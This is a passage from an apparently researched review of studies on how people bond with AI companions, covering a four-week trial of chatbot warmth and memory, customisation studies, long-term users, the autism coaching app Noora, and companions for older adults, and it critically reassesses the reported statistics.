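Over the same four weeks, perceived understanding fell by 1.70 points a week, and it fell faster with warmer versions. According to the intimacy theory behind the short experiments, people grow closer because they feel understood. In this trial, people became sadder about parting from the chatbot even as they felt less understood by it. Habit could produce that pattern, and so could losing a regular occasion to talk. Kirk and colleagues contrast it with a good human relationship, in which the early excitement also wears off but the understanding grows.

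#### Saying goodbye

The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either have a last conversation to say goodbye or finish at once. The pay was fixed, so participants who stayed to say goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

Forty-four percent of participants chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, against 35.9 among those who left without doing so, which suggests that the questionnaire item measures something real. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. If 44% said goodbye after a month, that ratio implies about 28% after one session, so the month-long group was roughly 1.6 times as likely to do so. Some of the goodbyes were presumably politeness,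 since more than a quarter of people said goodbye to a chatbot they had only just met.

Overall, people did not say goodbye reliably more often to warm versions than to cold ones (p = 0.387). The rate was highest for a moderately warm chatbot, but it was also high for the coldest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth. Perhaps some of them had hoped for a friendlier ending. The behavioural test supports an effect of warmth less strongly than the questionnaires do.

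Participants also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks with a warm version raised the rating by 5.83 points compared with a cold one. A single session had no significant effect a month later. Repeated contact with warm chatbots may therefore create some of the demand for them, although the researchers did not track whether participants later sought AI companionship.

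#### The dose that worked best

With five strengths, Kirk and colleagues could plot a dose-response curve, which rose and then fell on most measures. Engagement, attachment, users' sense of the chatbot as a friend and their wish for future companionship were all highest at a multiplier of +0.5 and lower at +1.

The preliminary study found little loss of coherence at that strength, so incoherent replies don't explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues suggest something like the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. People may not accept software that gushes or reminisces about a life it never had. Because the trial tested only five strengths, the data show only that the peak lies somewhere between the unsteered model and the full vector. The result is still useful to designers, since giving a companion more emotion and more of a life story can weaken the bond.

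#### The effect of the topic

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.61 points compared with political ones, about three times the effect of warmth. They also raised self-disclosure by 6.66 points and perceived understanding by 3.52. The gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

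Part of that gap comes from the questions, because a talk about a difficult manager yields advice that a person can act on the next day, and a debate about transport policy seldom does. A more revealing result is that people relied increasingly on emotional conversations while enjoying them less. These conversations started 3.9 points ahead of the political ones on likeability and 2.6 points ahead on engagement, but both leads shrank. Over the month, participants rated them 4.34 points less helpful than the political ones.

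### What memory changed

Earlier in 2025, Kirk and a different group of co-authors had argued that a chatbot feels more like a partner in a relationship when it stores knowledge about the user. The trial tested this argument, and memory mattered much less than warmth.

Participants noticed the memory feature. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember previous conversations, those who had the version with memory gave an average of 83.6 out of 100, and those who had the version without it gave 33.0. Memory had little or no effect on everything else.

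| Outcome | Warm instead of cold | Memory instead of none |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 points | No reliable difference |
| Likeable | +5.44 points | No reliable difference |
| Helpful | +0.22 points (not significant) | No reliable difference |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 points | +2.98 points |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 points | +4.53 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) | No reliable difference |
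| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) | No reliable difference |

Memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend and AI as somewhat more conscious. Kirk and colleagues conclude that memory improved some markers of the relationship but mostly had no effect, and they report no increase in separation distress or goodbyes. These results give little support to the idea that personalisation strengthens a bond. Memory also had no detectable effect on helpfulness, which is surprising because people might at least be expected to find it useful not to repeat themselves.

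Kirk and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call an illusion of personalisation. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember than those with a cold version did. A reply such as "That sounds just like the sort of thing you'd worry about" implies that the chatbot knows the user, and the user may not check whether it does. If warmth already makes people feel that a chatbot knows them, real memory adds less.

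The illusion can explain only part of the result. Real memory moved the same rating by about 50 points, nearly four times as much as the illusion did, yet barely changed how people felt about the chatbot. If the illusion were reducing the effect of memory, memory should have mattered more in the cold versions, where the illusion was weaker, but the researchers describe no such pattern.

The trial's design may have limited the effect of memory. Participants chose from a new menu of subjects each day and talked for only a few minutes, so the chatbot had few natural chances to return to something a user had said earlier. Half of them discussed government policy, where remembering a user's worries hardly helps. A summary can also record that a user has a sister but leave out what the user said about her. Memory might matter more over six months, or to a bereaved user who doesn't want to explain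 the loss twice.

Even so, the result bears on the thought experiment by Fabes and colleagues, who predicted that the relationship would feel like a different one to a user if the same companion lacked their shared history. People in this trial who never had a shared history with their chatbot liked it as much as those who did. That doesn't refute the prediction, because nobody had a history taken away, and losing one could hurt even if having it had brought little pleasure.

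### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret the fading appeal and growing sadness using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can want something without liking it much. For example, a smoker may go out in the rain for the tenth cigarette of the day and get little enjoyment from it.

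The researchers measured liking by ratings of engagement and likeability, and wanting by separation distress. They estimated whether each had risen or fallen for each participant over the month, which gave four profiles.

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Disengagement | Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Satiation | Up | Down | 13.8% |
| Dependency | Down | Up | 23.0% |

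Nearly two-thirds of participants had liking and wanting that moved in the same direction. Just under a quarter fitted the profile that Kirk and colleagues call dependency, which is a stronger label than the evidence supports. The profile uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking fell from 80 to 78 while their sadness rose from 10 to 14 would qualify, although 14 out of 100 is not much sadness. Feeling sad that a pleasant routine is over is also very different from emotional dependence.

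The overall share of people counted as wanting the chatbot more may also be too high. Each person rated their sadness only four times, and with so few ratings the statistical method pulls individual trends towards the average, which was upward. The count may therefore include some people whose sadness barely changed. This matters less when comparing the warm and cold versions, because the method treated everyone alike.

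#### Working out the number needed to harm

For that comparison Kirk and colleagues use a measure from epidemiology. The number needed to harm is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show the dependency profile. They derive this number from an odds ratio of 1.28, and the conversion depends on how common the profile is among people with a cold chatbot. Since 23.0% of all participants had the profile, we can assume for illustration that 21% of those with a cold chatbot did.

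- The odds for that group are 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266.
- Multiplying by the odds ratio gives the odds with a warm chatbot: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
- Turned back into a risk, that is 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4%.
- The risk has gone up by 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

The number needed to harm is 23, which matches the 23% of participants only by coincidence. It can't be applied directly to users outside this trial. If only 10% of people would have shown the profile with a cold chatbot, the same odds ratio would give a number needed to harm of about 41.

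The estimate is also imprecise. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025, which would be 0.05 in a test for a change in either direction. An effect close to zero is therefore hard to exclude. The evidence is firmer for the combination most like real companionship, a warm chatbot and emotional conversations. Compared with a cold chatbot and political conversations, this combination had an odds ratio of 1.70 and a number needed to harm of 11 (p = 0.002).

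Gausen (2025) likens this pattern to addiction in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research. But Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues point to two differences between their results and addiction. A larger dose usually makes an addiction worse, but their strongest dose put people off. Severe addiction also persists despite harm, whereas their participants' health stayed much the same.

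### Health after a month

Before and after the four weeks, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connectedness. The answers fell into two clusters, which the researchers named emotional health and social health. They report changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores usually vary.

The warm versions produced a stronger bond than the cold ones, but warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect was zero for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) and 0.04 standard deviations for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect over a month.

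The warm versions lifted people's mood for a while. In the emotional conversations, participants recorded how they felt just before and after talking, and those with a warm version ended up 2.53 points more positive than those with a cold one. That lift shrank by 0.12 points a session, or more than two points over the month. The week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues found similarly short-lived relief from loneliness.

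People who discussed their own feelings and problems for a month finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of −0.06 standard deviations (interval −0.11 to −0.01). That difference would be too small to notice in any one person, but it goes against the common assumption that talking things over with a chatbot does people good.

Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session, to find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm or the political ones had done good. Compared with the one-session group, emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations higher among people who talked about politics and about the same among those who had emotional conversations. (The printed interval for the first figure, 0.08 to 0.25, hardly fits an estimate of 0.09 and may be a misprint.) They interpret this as an opportunity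 cost, meaning that the time spent on emotional conversations did no damage but could have gone to something better.

That reading relies on a non-randomised comparison between the two studies. The month-long participants also had a daily task, regular pay and weekly follow-ups, any of which might have cheered them up. Thinking about their troubles every day might also have changed how they answered a questionnaire about them. The difference between the two topics is better supported, because the researchers assigned the topics at random.

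If the harm comes from the time people spend with AI, other uses of AI should cause it too. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely and saw more people, although most had been using the assistants for work and other practical tasks.

### How close the trial comes to ordinary use

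In a survey before the trial, 33% of the 2,028 adults who signed up said they had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product built for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have turned to AI in this way. The sample matched the UK census on age, gender and race, but it came from a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and such people may well use AI more than others do.

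Kirk and colleagues also measured how warm commercial models had become. They gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and used GPT-4.1 to score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the trial's chatbot at a multiplier of 0.28. That is a little over halfway from the unsteered model to the strength that produced the most attachment. If the trend continued, assistants not sold as companions would have reached that strength soon afterwards. The scores are a rough measure because they come from a single language model, and the series stops in 2025.

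The trial's chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model that was old by the standards of late 2026. Kirk and colleagues chose it because a steering vector requires access to a model's activations. They describe it as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time. A stronger model would use its memory with more tact and might be less tiresome at full strength. The results on memory and the best dose are therefore the most likely to change with a better model. It is harder to guess whether the chatbot's appeal would still fade, since more capable chatbots might stay interesting for longer or just raise people's expectations.

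Pay also limits what the trial can show. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, so their steady attendance is not evidence that they wanted to return. They could not talk to the chatbot whenever they wanted, such as late at night after an argument, and they lost money if they stopped taking part. The standard in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* includes a record of the person seeking contact, so by that standard the trial cannot show that anyone became attached. The weekly tasks, in which participants discussed with the chatbot moral dilemmas or whether to give part of a bonus to charity, were also unlike the way friends usually behave.

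The trial measured the average effect of giving members of the public a companion they had not asked for. An average of zero can hide gains for some people and losses for others. The trial didn't exclude lonely people, but it wasn't designed around them either, and Kirk and colleagues warn that vulnerable users may face harms that a study of the general population would miss. Participants also had no say in the chatbot's name, character or memory, whereas many people who keep a companion for months put a lot of work into all three.

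## What users say about customising a companion and building a history with it

People who have customised their companion often say that doing so brought them closer to it, and long-term users describe the companion's memory as a shared history. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the four-week trial, in which adding memory changed little.

### What people change

Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, put open-ended questions to 169 people in Britain and the United States. All had customised an AI in a lasting way, for instance by writing standing instructions for ChatGPT or creating a character. Such people were hard to find, and the researchers screened out 858 of the 1,071 people who began the survey. They then dropped another 28 who seemed to have used AI to write their answers.

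Most of those who remained were not looking for a companion. About 63% had customised ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, and 89% used their AI for practical help. When explaining why they had customised it, 83% said they wanted it to be more useful and 40% said they wanted emotional support or company. Many gave both reasons. Others wanted an AI they could trust (24%) or one that would disagree with them more (19%).

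Participants who wanted company usually asked for an AI that was warm, patient, funny and non-judgemental. But one participant made the AI colder to feel more in control, and another tried to stop it from flattering them and largely failed. About 70% revised their settings after setup.

In response to a separate question, 41% of all participants said they had involved the AI in choosing its own settings. Many only wanted help with wording, but some thought a companion should have a say in its name or personality, and one said this was a relationship, not a dictatorship. So users sometimes attribute "needs" to a companion without the developer prompting them to.

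Many participants said customisation had made the AI feel more personal, and some felt more attached to it. They also described a sense of ownership, which for some brought pride and a feeling of responsibility for keeping the companion going. However, they were answering a question about how customising the AI "affects your relationship with it", which assumes both a relationship and an effect. A sizeable group rejected that premise and said the AI was still a tool, however they had changed its manner.

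In a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues, cited by Skjuve and colleagues, people who customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it made mistakes.

That forgiveness could be a problem, because customisation also raised people's confidence in the AI. Several participants trusted its answers more because they had set its tone, sources or limits, and one put its accuracy at over 90%. Skjuve and colleagues did not check whether the customised systems were more accurate. They point out that many people had asked for warmth, which was linked to more errors and more agreement with false beliefs in the work on warmth training.

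### Companions made from cherished objects

*Deco* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took customisation further by building a companion from something the user already loved. Users photograph a soft toy or keepsake from several angles and describe its history. The software turns the photographs into an animated pixel-art character and the history into a personality. It also limits what the character knows, so a toy seal tilts its head at an equation instead of solving it. Between conversations, the software invents activities for the character and records them in an illustrated diary. Users can also point their phone's camera at the toy to see speech bubbles beside it, and the character reacts when they pat it.

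In the laboratory, 25 people spent about half an hour with Deco and half an hour with a comparison companion, in varying order. Both companions used the same language model and memory system. For the comparison companion, participants picked an avatar from a selection, gave it a name, wrote its backstory and chose its personality traits. They rated their emotional bond with Deco at 5.80 out of 7 and their bond with the comparison companion at 3.36, and 24 of the 25 preferred Deco overall.

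The comparison companion scored lower even though users had customised it. Twelve people gave it real memories of their cherished object and still felt a stronger bond with Deco. So half an hour with a companion they had designed themselves was not enough to create a strong bond.

Deco's high score of 5.80 is harder to credit to the software, because Jiang and colleagues recruited only people who had been attached to an object for at least six months. They describe the bond as one that Deco inherited, so some of the score presumably reflects fondness for the toy. They also wrote the bond scale themselves and had not validated it, and participants could probably guess which companion was the new invention.

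People's messages to the two companions only partly fit the intimacy theory. They talked more about their own lives with the comparison companion (24.8% of messages, against 13.7% with Deco), yet felt closer to Deco. They asked Deco about its own day more often, and its diary gave them something to ask about. But keeping the character true to the object limited what it could talk about. A companion based on a bag could report little more than guarding the owner's earphones, and six people thought the comparison companion had more of a life of its own.

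Seventeen of the participants then used Deco however they liked for a week. At the end, their bond scores averaged 6.04. Well-being rose from 2.65 to 3.01 on a six-point scale, and loneliness did not change reliably. There was no comparison group, so the rise in well-being may have nothing to do with Deco.

People who used Deco more did not report stronger bonds. In interviews, participants attributed the bond to particular kinds of engagement, such as seeking comfort, making up scenes together or seeing an ordinary meal recorded in the diary. The most sceptical participant warmed to the companion after it supported them during a family argument. Depth of feeling may well matter more than the amount of talk, but the numbers are weak evidence for this. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, and most of the bond ratings were close to the top of the scale. Emotional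 engagement also backfired for one woman, who began to hide her bad moods because the companion's mood sank with hers.

### Memory as a shared history

A week is too short to build much of a history with a companion. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. One user's chatbot had stored a memory involving someone who later died. When the chatbot mentioned that person, the user felt less alone in remembering them. Another user said they had taught their companion so much that it could work out why they were anxious. A third user's companion used its memory more practically, asking about things in their calendar.

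Eom and Renner argue that users come to experience technical features as qualities of a partner. Stored text makes them feel known, and a service that is always available makes them feel that someone is always there. They also argue that these meanings accumulate, so the same memory feature can matter more after a year than in the first week.

Some users became more involved over time, while others became less so. One man created a character to help him learn a new healthcare job and ended up calling her a friend. Another user got married and now only checks in occasionally, as if on "a little zoo that lives in my computer". A third used a therapy chatbot every day for six months, then deleted it after learning to manage without it. Eom and Renner recruited through Reddit forums about AI companions, where people who tried one and lost interest are probably underrepresented.

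Users can also customise a companion's memory by erasing parts of their shared history. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, interviewed 30 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT, and list both customisation and memory among the attractions. One woman asked her Replika whether, if it loved her unconditionally, it should advise her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted a week or two away. Heartbroken, she begged its forgiveness, then erased the exchange from its memory.

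### How quickly a bond forms

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI about their existing companions. Of these, 110 then chatted once a week with a new, plain chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 with brief instructions to act as a companion, listen and keep its replies short. After each chat, they rated it on the same seven-point scales they had used for their own companions.

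On every measure, people's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the new chatbot. After a single conversation, attachment to the chatbot was only 0.30 points lower than attachment to their own companion, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Hwang and colleagues call this a carry-over effect. It may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires, since someone who rates one chatbot highly may rate any chatbot highly. The survey answers were closely related. The researchers tested 840 possible chains leading from how users saw their companion to how it affected them, and nearly all were significant, which makes it hard to say what causes what.

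The second week was the first in which the new chatbot could draw on an earlier conversation. That week it fell further behind on 16 of 22 measures, and the gap in attachment grew to 0.79 points. Fading novelty could explain the drop, so there is no reason to attribute it to memory, but memory brought no visible improvement either. Ratings then recovered, and by the fourth week the attachment gap had narrowed to 0.24 points.

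Hwang and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that people can develop much the same relationship with a plain chatbot in about a month. Only 84 of the 110 participants remained in the fourth week, and those who left may have liked the chatbot less. The chatbot also barely caught up with people's own companions on a scale with items such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me", starting 0.92 points behind and finishing 0.81 behind. This fits the idea that a shared history makes a companion hard to replace, but people's own companions also differed from the chatbot in character, appearance and the effort users had put into them.

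Conversation logs avoid some of the problems of questionnaires. In a master's thesis, *Bonding with AI*, Xu (2025) analysed 44,683 interactions between 8,631 users and their AI companions over three months. Xu measured how much intimacy, passion and commitment users expressed, which are the three parts of love in a psychological theory. Users expressed more of all three as they interacted more, but the increases became smaller. They expressed more love to companions in roles such as romantic partner than to those in service roles.

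Users who expressed more intimacy in their first interaction were also more likely to continue. Because less enthusiastic users drop out more often, the average warmth of the remaining conversations can rise even if nobody's feelings change. Users may also be role-playing when they express love to a character written as a romantic partner. But if the pattern does reflect real feeling, that feeling grows fastest early on, well within the length of the four-week trial.

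### Comparison with human relationships

Some established users rate these relationships highly, even compared with human ones. In *The Imitation of Intimacy*, Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 Americans with a partner they saw in person, 50 with a long-distance partner and 50 in an intimate relationship with an AI. After adjusting for intimacy, age and loneliness, they found no significant difference in satisfaction between the groups.

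Adjusting for intimacy removes one of the main ways in which an AI relationship could be less satisfying. Intimacy was the strongest predictor of satisfaction, and people with an AI partner reported less of it (5.70 out of 7, compared with 6.16 for long-distance partners and 6.18 for partners seen in person). The result therefore means that AI and human relationships were about equally satisfying if they were equally intimate, which on average they weren't. Masterson and colleagues had also accepted only AI users who confirmed that their relationship was intimate, and anyone badly dissatisfied had probably already left.

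### Why these accounts differ from the trial

#### People who customise may already be attached

Nearly all of these studies selected people who had a bond or a strong interest in one. Jiang and colleagues screened for attachment to an object, Masterson and colleagues for intimacy, and Eom and Renner recruited from enthusiasts' forums. Kirk and colleagues instead gave a chatbot to members of the public who had not asked for a companion. Hwang and colleagues' carry-over effect suggests that this selection could matter a lot, since people who already had companions took to a plain chatbot almost at once.

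This probably explains much of the difference in how strong the bonds are, but it explains less well why users attribute their bonds to memory and customisation. It also doesn't fit most of Skjuve and colleagues' participants, who wanted better help with their work and in some cases grew fonder of the AI after changing it.

#### Choosing may differ from being assigned

The trial tested personalisation, not customisation, so its result for memory cannot contradict people who say that designing a companion brought them closer to it. Choosing a companion's traits could help by creating a sense of ownership, as in the experiment by Song and colleagues, or by producing a better fit. Skjuve and colleagues' participants adjusted warmth up or down, so assigning it at random will give some people a companion warmer than they would have chosen.

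The comparison companion in the Deco study gives reason not to expect too much from choice, but people had it for only half an hour. This is the least tested of the four explanations.

#### A month may be too short

Participants in the trial talked to their chatbot for at most about 200 minutes over the month. Some of the people Eom and Renner interviewed could talk to theirs for that long in a couple of days. The user whose chatbot remembered a dead friend or relative valued a kind of memory that a month of short chats on set topics could hardly produce.

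However, bonds do not seem to need long to form. Hwang and colleagues found substantial attachment after one conversation, and in Xu's logs, expressed love grew fastest early on. If time is the explanation, memory must become valuable slowly even though attachment forms fast. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from people looking back on relationships they chose to continue.

#### Users may credit memory for what warmth did

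In the trial, people thought that a warm chatbot remembered them better even when it had no memory. Something similar may have happened with Deco. Participants rated its memory 5.72 out of 7 and the comparison companion's 3.69, although the two shared a memory system. Part of that gap may be real, because Deco came with two days of ready-made diary entries. After the week at home, participants also gave the memory feature most of the credit for making the companion seem present and independent. Jiang and colleagues had built other parts of the software for that purpose, but users saw the results through the diary and couldn't see which component had produced them.

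Misplaced credit is a good explanation when users describe a general feeling of being known, but not when they say a companion reminded them of an appointment or brought up a particular person who had died, because a warm tone alone can't produce those details.

Prior attachment and misplaced credit are the explanations with the most evidence, and together they could account for most of the disagreement. Neither rules out a real benefit from choosing a companion's character or from years of shared history.

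### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would recruit people who already have a companion and people who have never wanted one, and measure their attachment at the start. It would then vary three things independently:

- **Warmth:** the companion is either warm or neutral.
- **Memory:** the companion has a real memory, no memory, or no memory but instructions to sound as if it knows the user.
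- **Choice:** half of the participants design their companion, and each of the others receives the design that one of them made.

Passing on the designs gives both halves the same range of companions, so a difference between the halves must come from choosing. To separate ownership from fit, the researchers could add a group in which they match each person's companion to that person's stated preferences without letting them choose it. Participants would use the companion freely for at least six months and report how close they felt and why.

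| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| People who customise are already attached | Attachment at the start predicts the later bond in every group, while choice and memory add little |
| Choosing differs from being assigned | People who designed a companion bond with it more than people who received the same design |
| A month is too short | Real memory makes little difference after one month and a clear difference after six |
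| Users credit memory for what warmth did | Warm companions create equally strong bonds with and without memory, and users without it still say that being remembered brought them closer |

More than one of these could turn out to be true. The experiment would also have to be large, because detecting whether memory matters more for one half of the participants than for the other takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, and the four-week trial already had about 2,000. Researchers would need to plan the ending carefully, since some users grieve when a companion changes or disappears. They would also have to keep questioning people who stopped using their companion, or the six-month results would again come mainly from enthusiasts.

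## Companions designed for autistic people, older adults, students and teenagers

Some people customise a companion themselves. Other companions come from designers who study a particular group, decide what its members need and choose features to meet those needs. These products should be a good test of whether designing around needs strengthens a bond, but in most studies of them researchers have asked only whether the product helps, not how users feel about it.

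### Practice in empathy for autistic people

Unlike most companions, Noora, a chatbot from Stanford University, is designed for the user to show empathy rather than receive it. It is for autistic people who want help responding when someone shares good or bad news. Specialists can teach this face to face, but they are expensive and many people have no access to one, according to *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), an account from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI.

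In each exercise, Noora presents a statement such as "My current job is too stressful". The user marks it as positive, neutral or negative, then types or speaks a reply. GPT-4 grades the reply and explains the grade. A good reply sets off confetti on the screen, and a poor one brings up a better answer that the researchers wrote in advance. They also wrote or checked all the roughly 330 statements, so GPT-4 generates only the feedback during the exercise.

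In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues report a randomised trial with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. Fifteen used Noora for about four weeks, aiming for ten exercises a day, five days a week, and the other fifteen went on a waiting list. Before and after this period, each participant had a video call of about 20 minutes with a specialist, who mentioned at least five pieces of good or bad news to test whether the skill of responding with empathy carried over from the software to conversation with a person.

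In the Noora group, the share of appropriate replies rose from 17% to 51%, while in the waiting group it went from 29% to 31%. The paper gives the average gain as 37.67 points, which doesn't match the 34-point difference between its own averages. If each conversation contained about five chances to respond, a 34-point rise would mean fewer than two extra appropriate replies per conversation. That is still a striking change after a month of short exercises.

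Besides being small, the trial did not keep its original random assignment. Because of a malfunction, the first ten people assigned to Noora saw some statements that did not call for empathy, so the researchers replaced these participants with ten new recruits. Two-thirds of the final Noora group therefore joined after the original assignment, which could no longer be relied on to make the two groups alike. The Noora group also started 12 points lower, and people who do unusually badly on a first test tend to do better on a second whatever happens in between. More data may follow, as the trial's registry entry, *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism*, lists an estimated enrolment of 540.

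Participants correctly marked statements as positive, neutral or negative 93% of the time. Most of them evidently recognised the emotion already, and Noora taught them how to word a response. Some autistic people object to this kind of training, citing the double empathy problem, the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. If the difficulty is mutual, training only the autistic person wrongly implies that one side is at fault. Koegel and colleagues acknowledge the objection and answer that they recruited people who wanted help, as 51 of 53 said they wished to improve their social skills. That is a fair answer about consent, but it leaves open whose standards the software applies. For example, Noora marked "Sorry to hear that. Me too" as wrong, although the human raters accepted it. Overall, the raters agreed with its grades 85% of the time.

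*Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second study of Noora, with three autistic interns at a hospital. The interns began using Noora at different times, and their job coaches slipped emotional remarks into ordinary conversation to see how they would respond. All three improved soon after starting. One had responded with empathy about half the time before using Noora and scored between 75% and 100% afterwards. The staggered starts make coincidence a less likely explanation, but three people are too few to show how well Noora would work for others.

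The trial did not measure users' bonds with Noora, which Koegel and colleagues had tried to prevent. Users cannot choose a subject or chat freely with Noora, partly because earlier research suggested that autistic adults may trust chatbots readily and become more isolated as a result. Noora's success suggests that software can meet a social need through repetition and feedback, but it does not support the idea that a stronger bond helps. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, similarly finds AI particularly effective for structured language skills.

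*AutismCarebot*, a thesis project, is much closer to the designers' claim. Its chatbot was trained on empathetic conversations and autism-specific data. It looks for words that suggest anxiety, sadness or overwhelm, and responds with clear validation and reassurance. A lonely autistic person might want that comfort, or might get more from the practice Noora offers. A trial comparing the two would be more informative than another comparison with a waiting list.

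### Company for older adults

ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, talks with them and encourages them to take their medication, exercise and get in touch with other people. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, the head of its maker, Intuition Robotics, described it as "more of a cheerleader" than a human.

The company says that each user has an average of 50 interactions a day with ElliQ. If so, people use it a great deal, but answering a pill reminder may count as an interaction just as a long talk does. The figure also doesn't measure whether users feel attached to the robot or less lonely. Support from outside the company is more general. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Park and colleagues see potential in ElliQ and similar robots, especially for people who live alone.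 That is a good reason to run a trial, but it doesn't show that the robots help.

The wider evidence on older adults is a little stronger. Yang and colleagues reviewed nine experimental studies of AI and loneliness in people aged about 50 and over. Six used social robots, two used voice assistants and one used a "digital human", an animated character that talks. Six of the nine studies reported a significant fall in loneliness.

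The studies were small, with 15 to 64 participants, and lasted from one week to three months. Six took place entirely in long-term care facilities, so they are better evidence about care home residents than about people living alone. Yang and colleagues rated the quality of four studies as high and five as moderate. These ratings seem generous, because three studies had no control group and the review's grading system starts studies without random assignment at "low".

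The results do not show that more elaborate tailoring works better. In one trial, people who spent time with Paro, a robotic seal that cannot talk, became less lonely than a control group. In another, loneliness did not fall significantly among people who used a robot that adapted its conversation to their cultural background. The studies differ too much to compare directly, and a small trial can easily miss a real benefit. Still, the pattern resembles the one in Niess and Woźniak's comparison of robot vacuum cleaners with smart speakers.

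It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the robots. In one of the successful studies, a robot called PIO led storytelling and gymnastics sessions, and participants became less lonely and their cognitive function improved. A human instructor leading the same sessions might have achieved as much. Yang and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful studies were too short or offered too little contact, since one lasted a week and another was a single session. They accept that nine such varied studies cannot support a firm conclusion.

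Loneliness was the main outcome in this research, but some researchers also tried to measure a bond, using scales of attachment to pets. These scales make sense for a robotic seal but would suit a talking companion such as ElliQ less well.

Researchers have paid hardly any attention to some needs of older people. Leaving hospital can suddenly end daily routines and regular contact with staff, just when someone is too weak to go out. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, found 32 relevant studies from 2020 to 2026, but most concerned either loneliness or the return home, not both. Studies of the return home rarely had loneliness as a main outcome, and none tested a companion that adapted its support as a person's circumstances changed after discharge. The review did not assess the quality of the studies, so their number does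 not show how strong the evidence is.

#### Companions in dementia care

There is a good practical case for companions in dementia care. Someone with dementia may ask every few minutes when their daughter is coming, and a machine can keep answering without becoming impatient. A robotic animal can offer comfort without conversation. Yang and colleagues cite research in which animatronic pets reduced loneliness, particularly among people who would struggle to look after a live one.

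The main objection is that people with dementia, unlike other users, may forget within minutes that the companion is a machine. They may then care or worry about a friend who doesn't exist. Forgetting also makes consent difficult, and someone who finds the companion upsetting may not be able to explain why. Another risk is that a care home short of staff will use the companion in place of visits.

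These objections are weaker for a robotic seal than for a talking companion that presents itself as a friend. A person can enjoy stroking the seal without believing anything false about it, and the seal cannot make promises. Some of the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed excluded people with severe cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, so the evidence is weakest for the people about whom the ethical question is hardest.

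### Everyday support for students

Many students feel they need help but don't get it, because they lack time, can't find a service or fear being judged. In a large American survey from 2024, 76% said they needed help with emotional or mental health problems, while 38% had seen a professional in the past year. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues cite these figures in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) as a reason for Flourish, an app meant to support students before they become ill.

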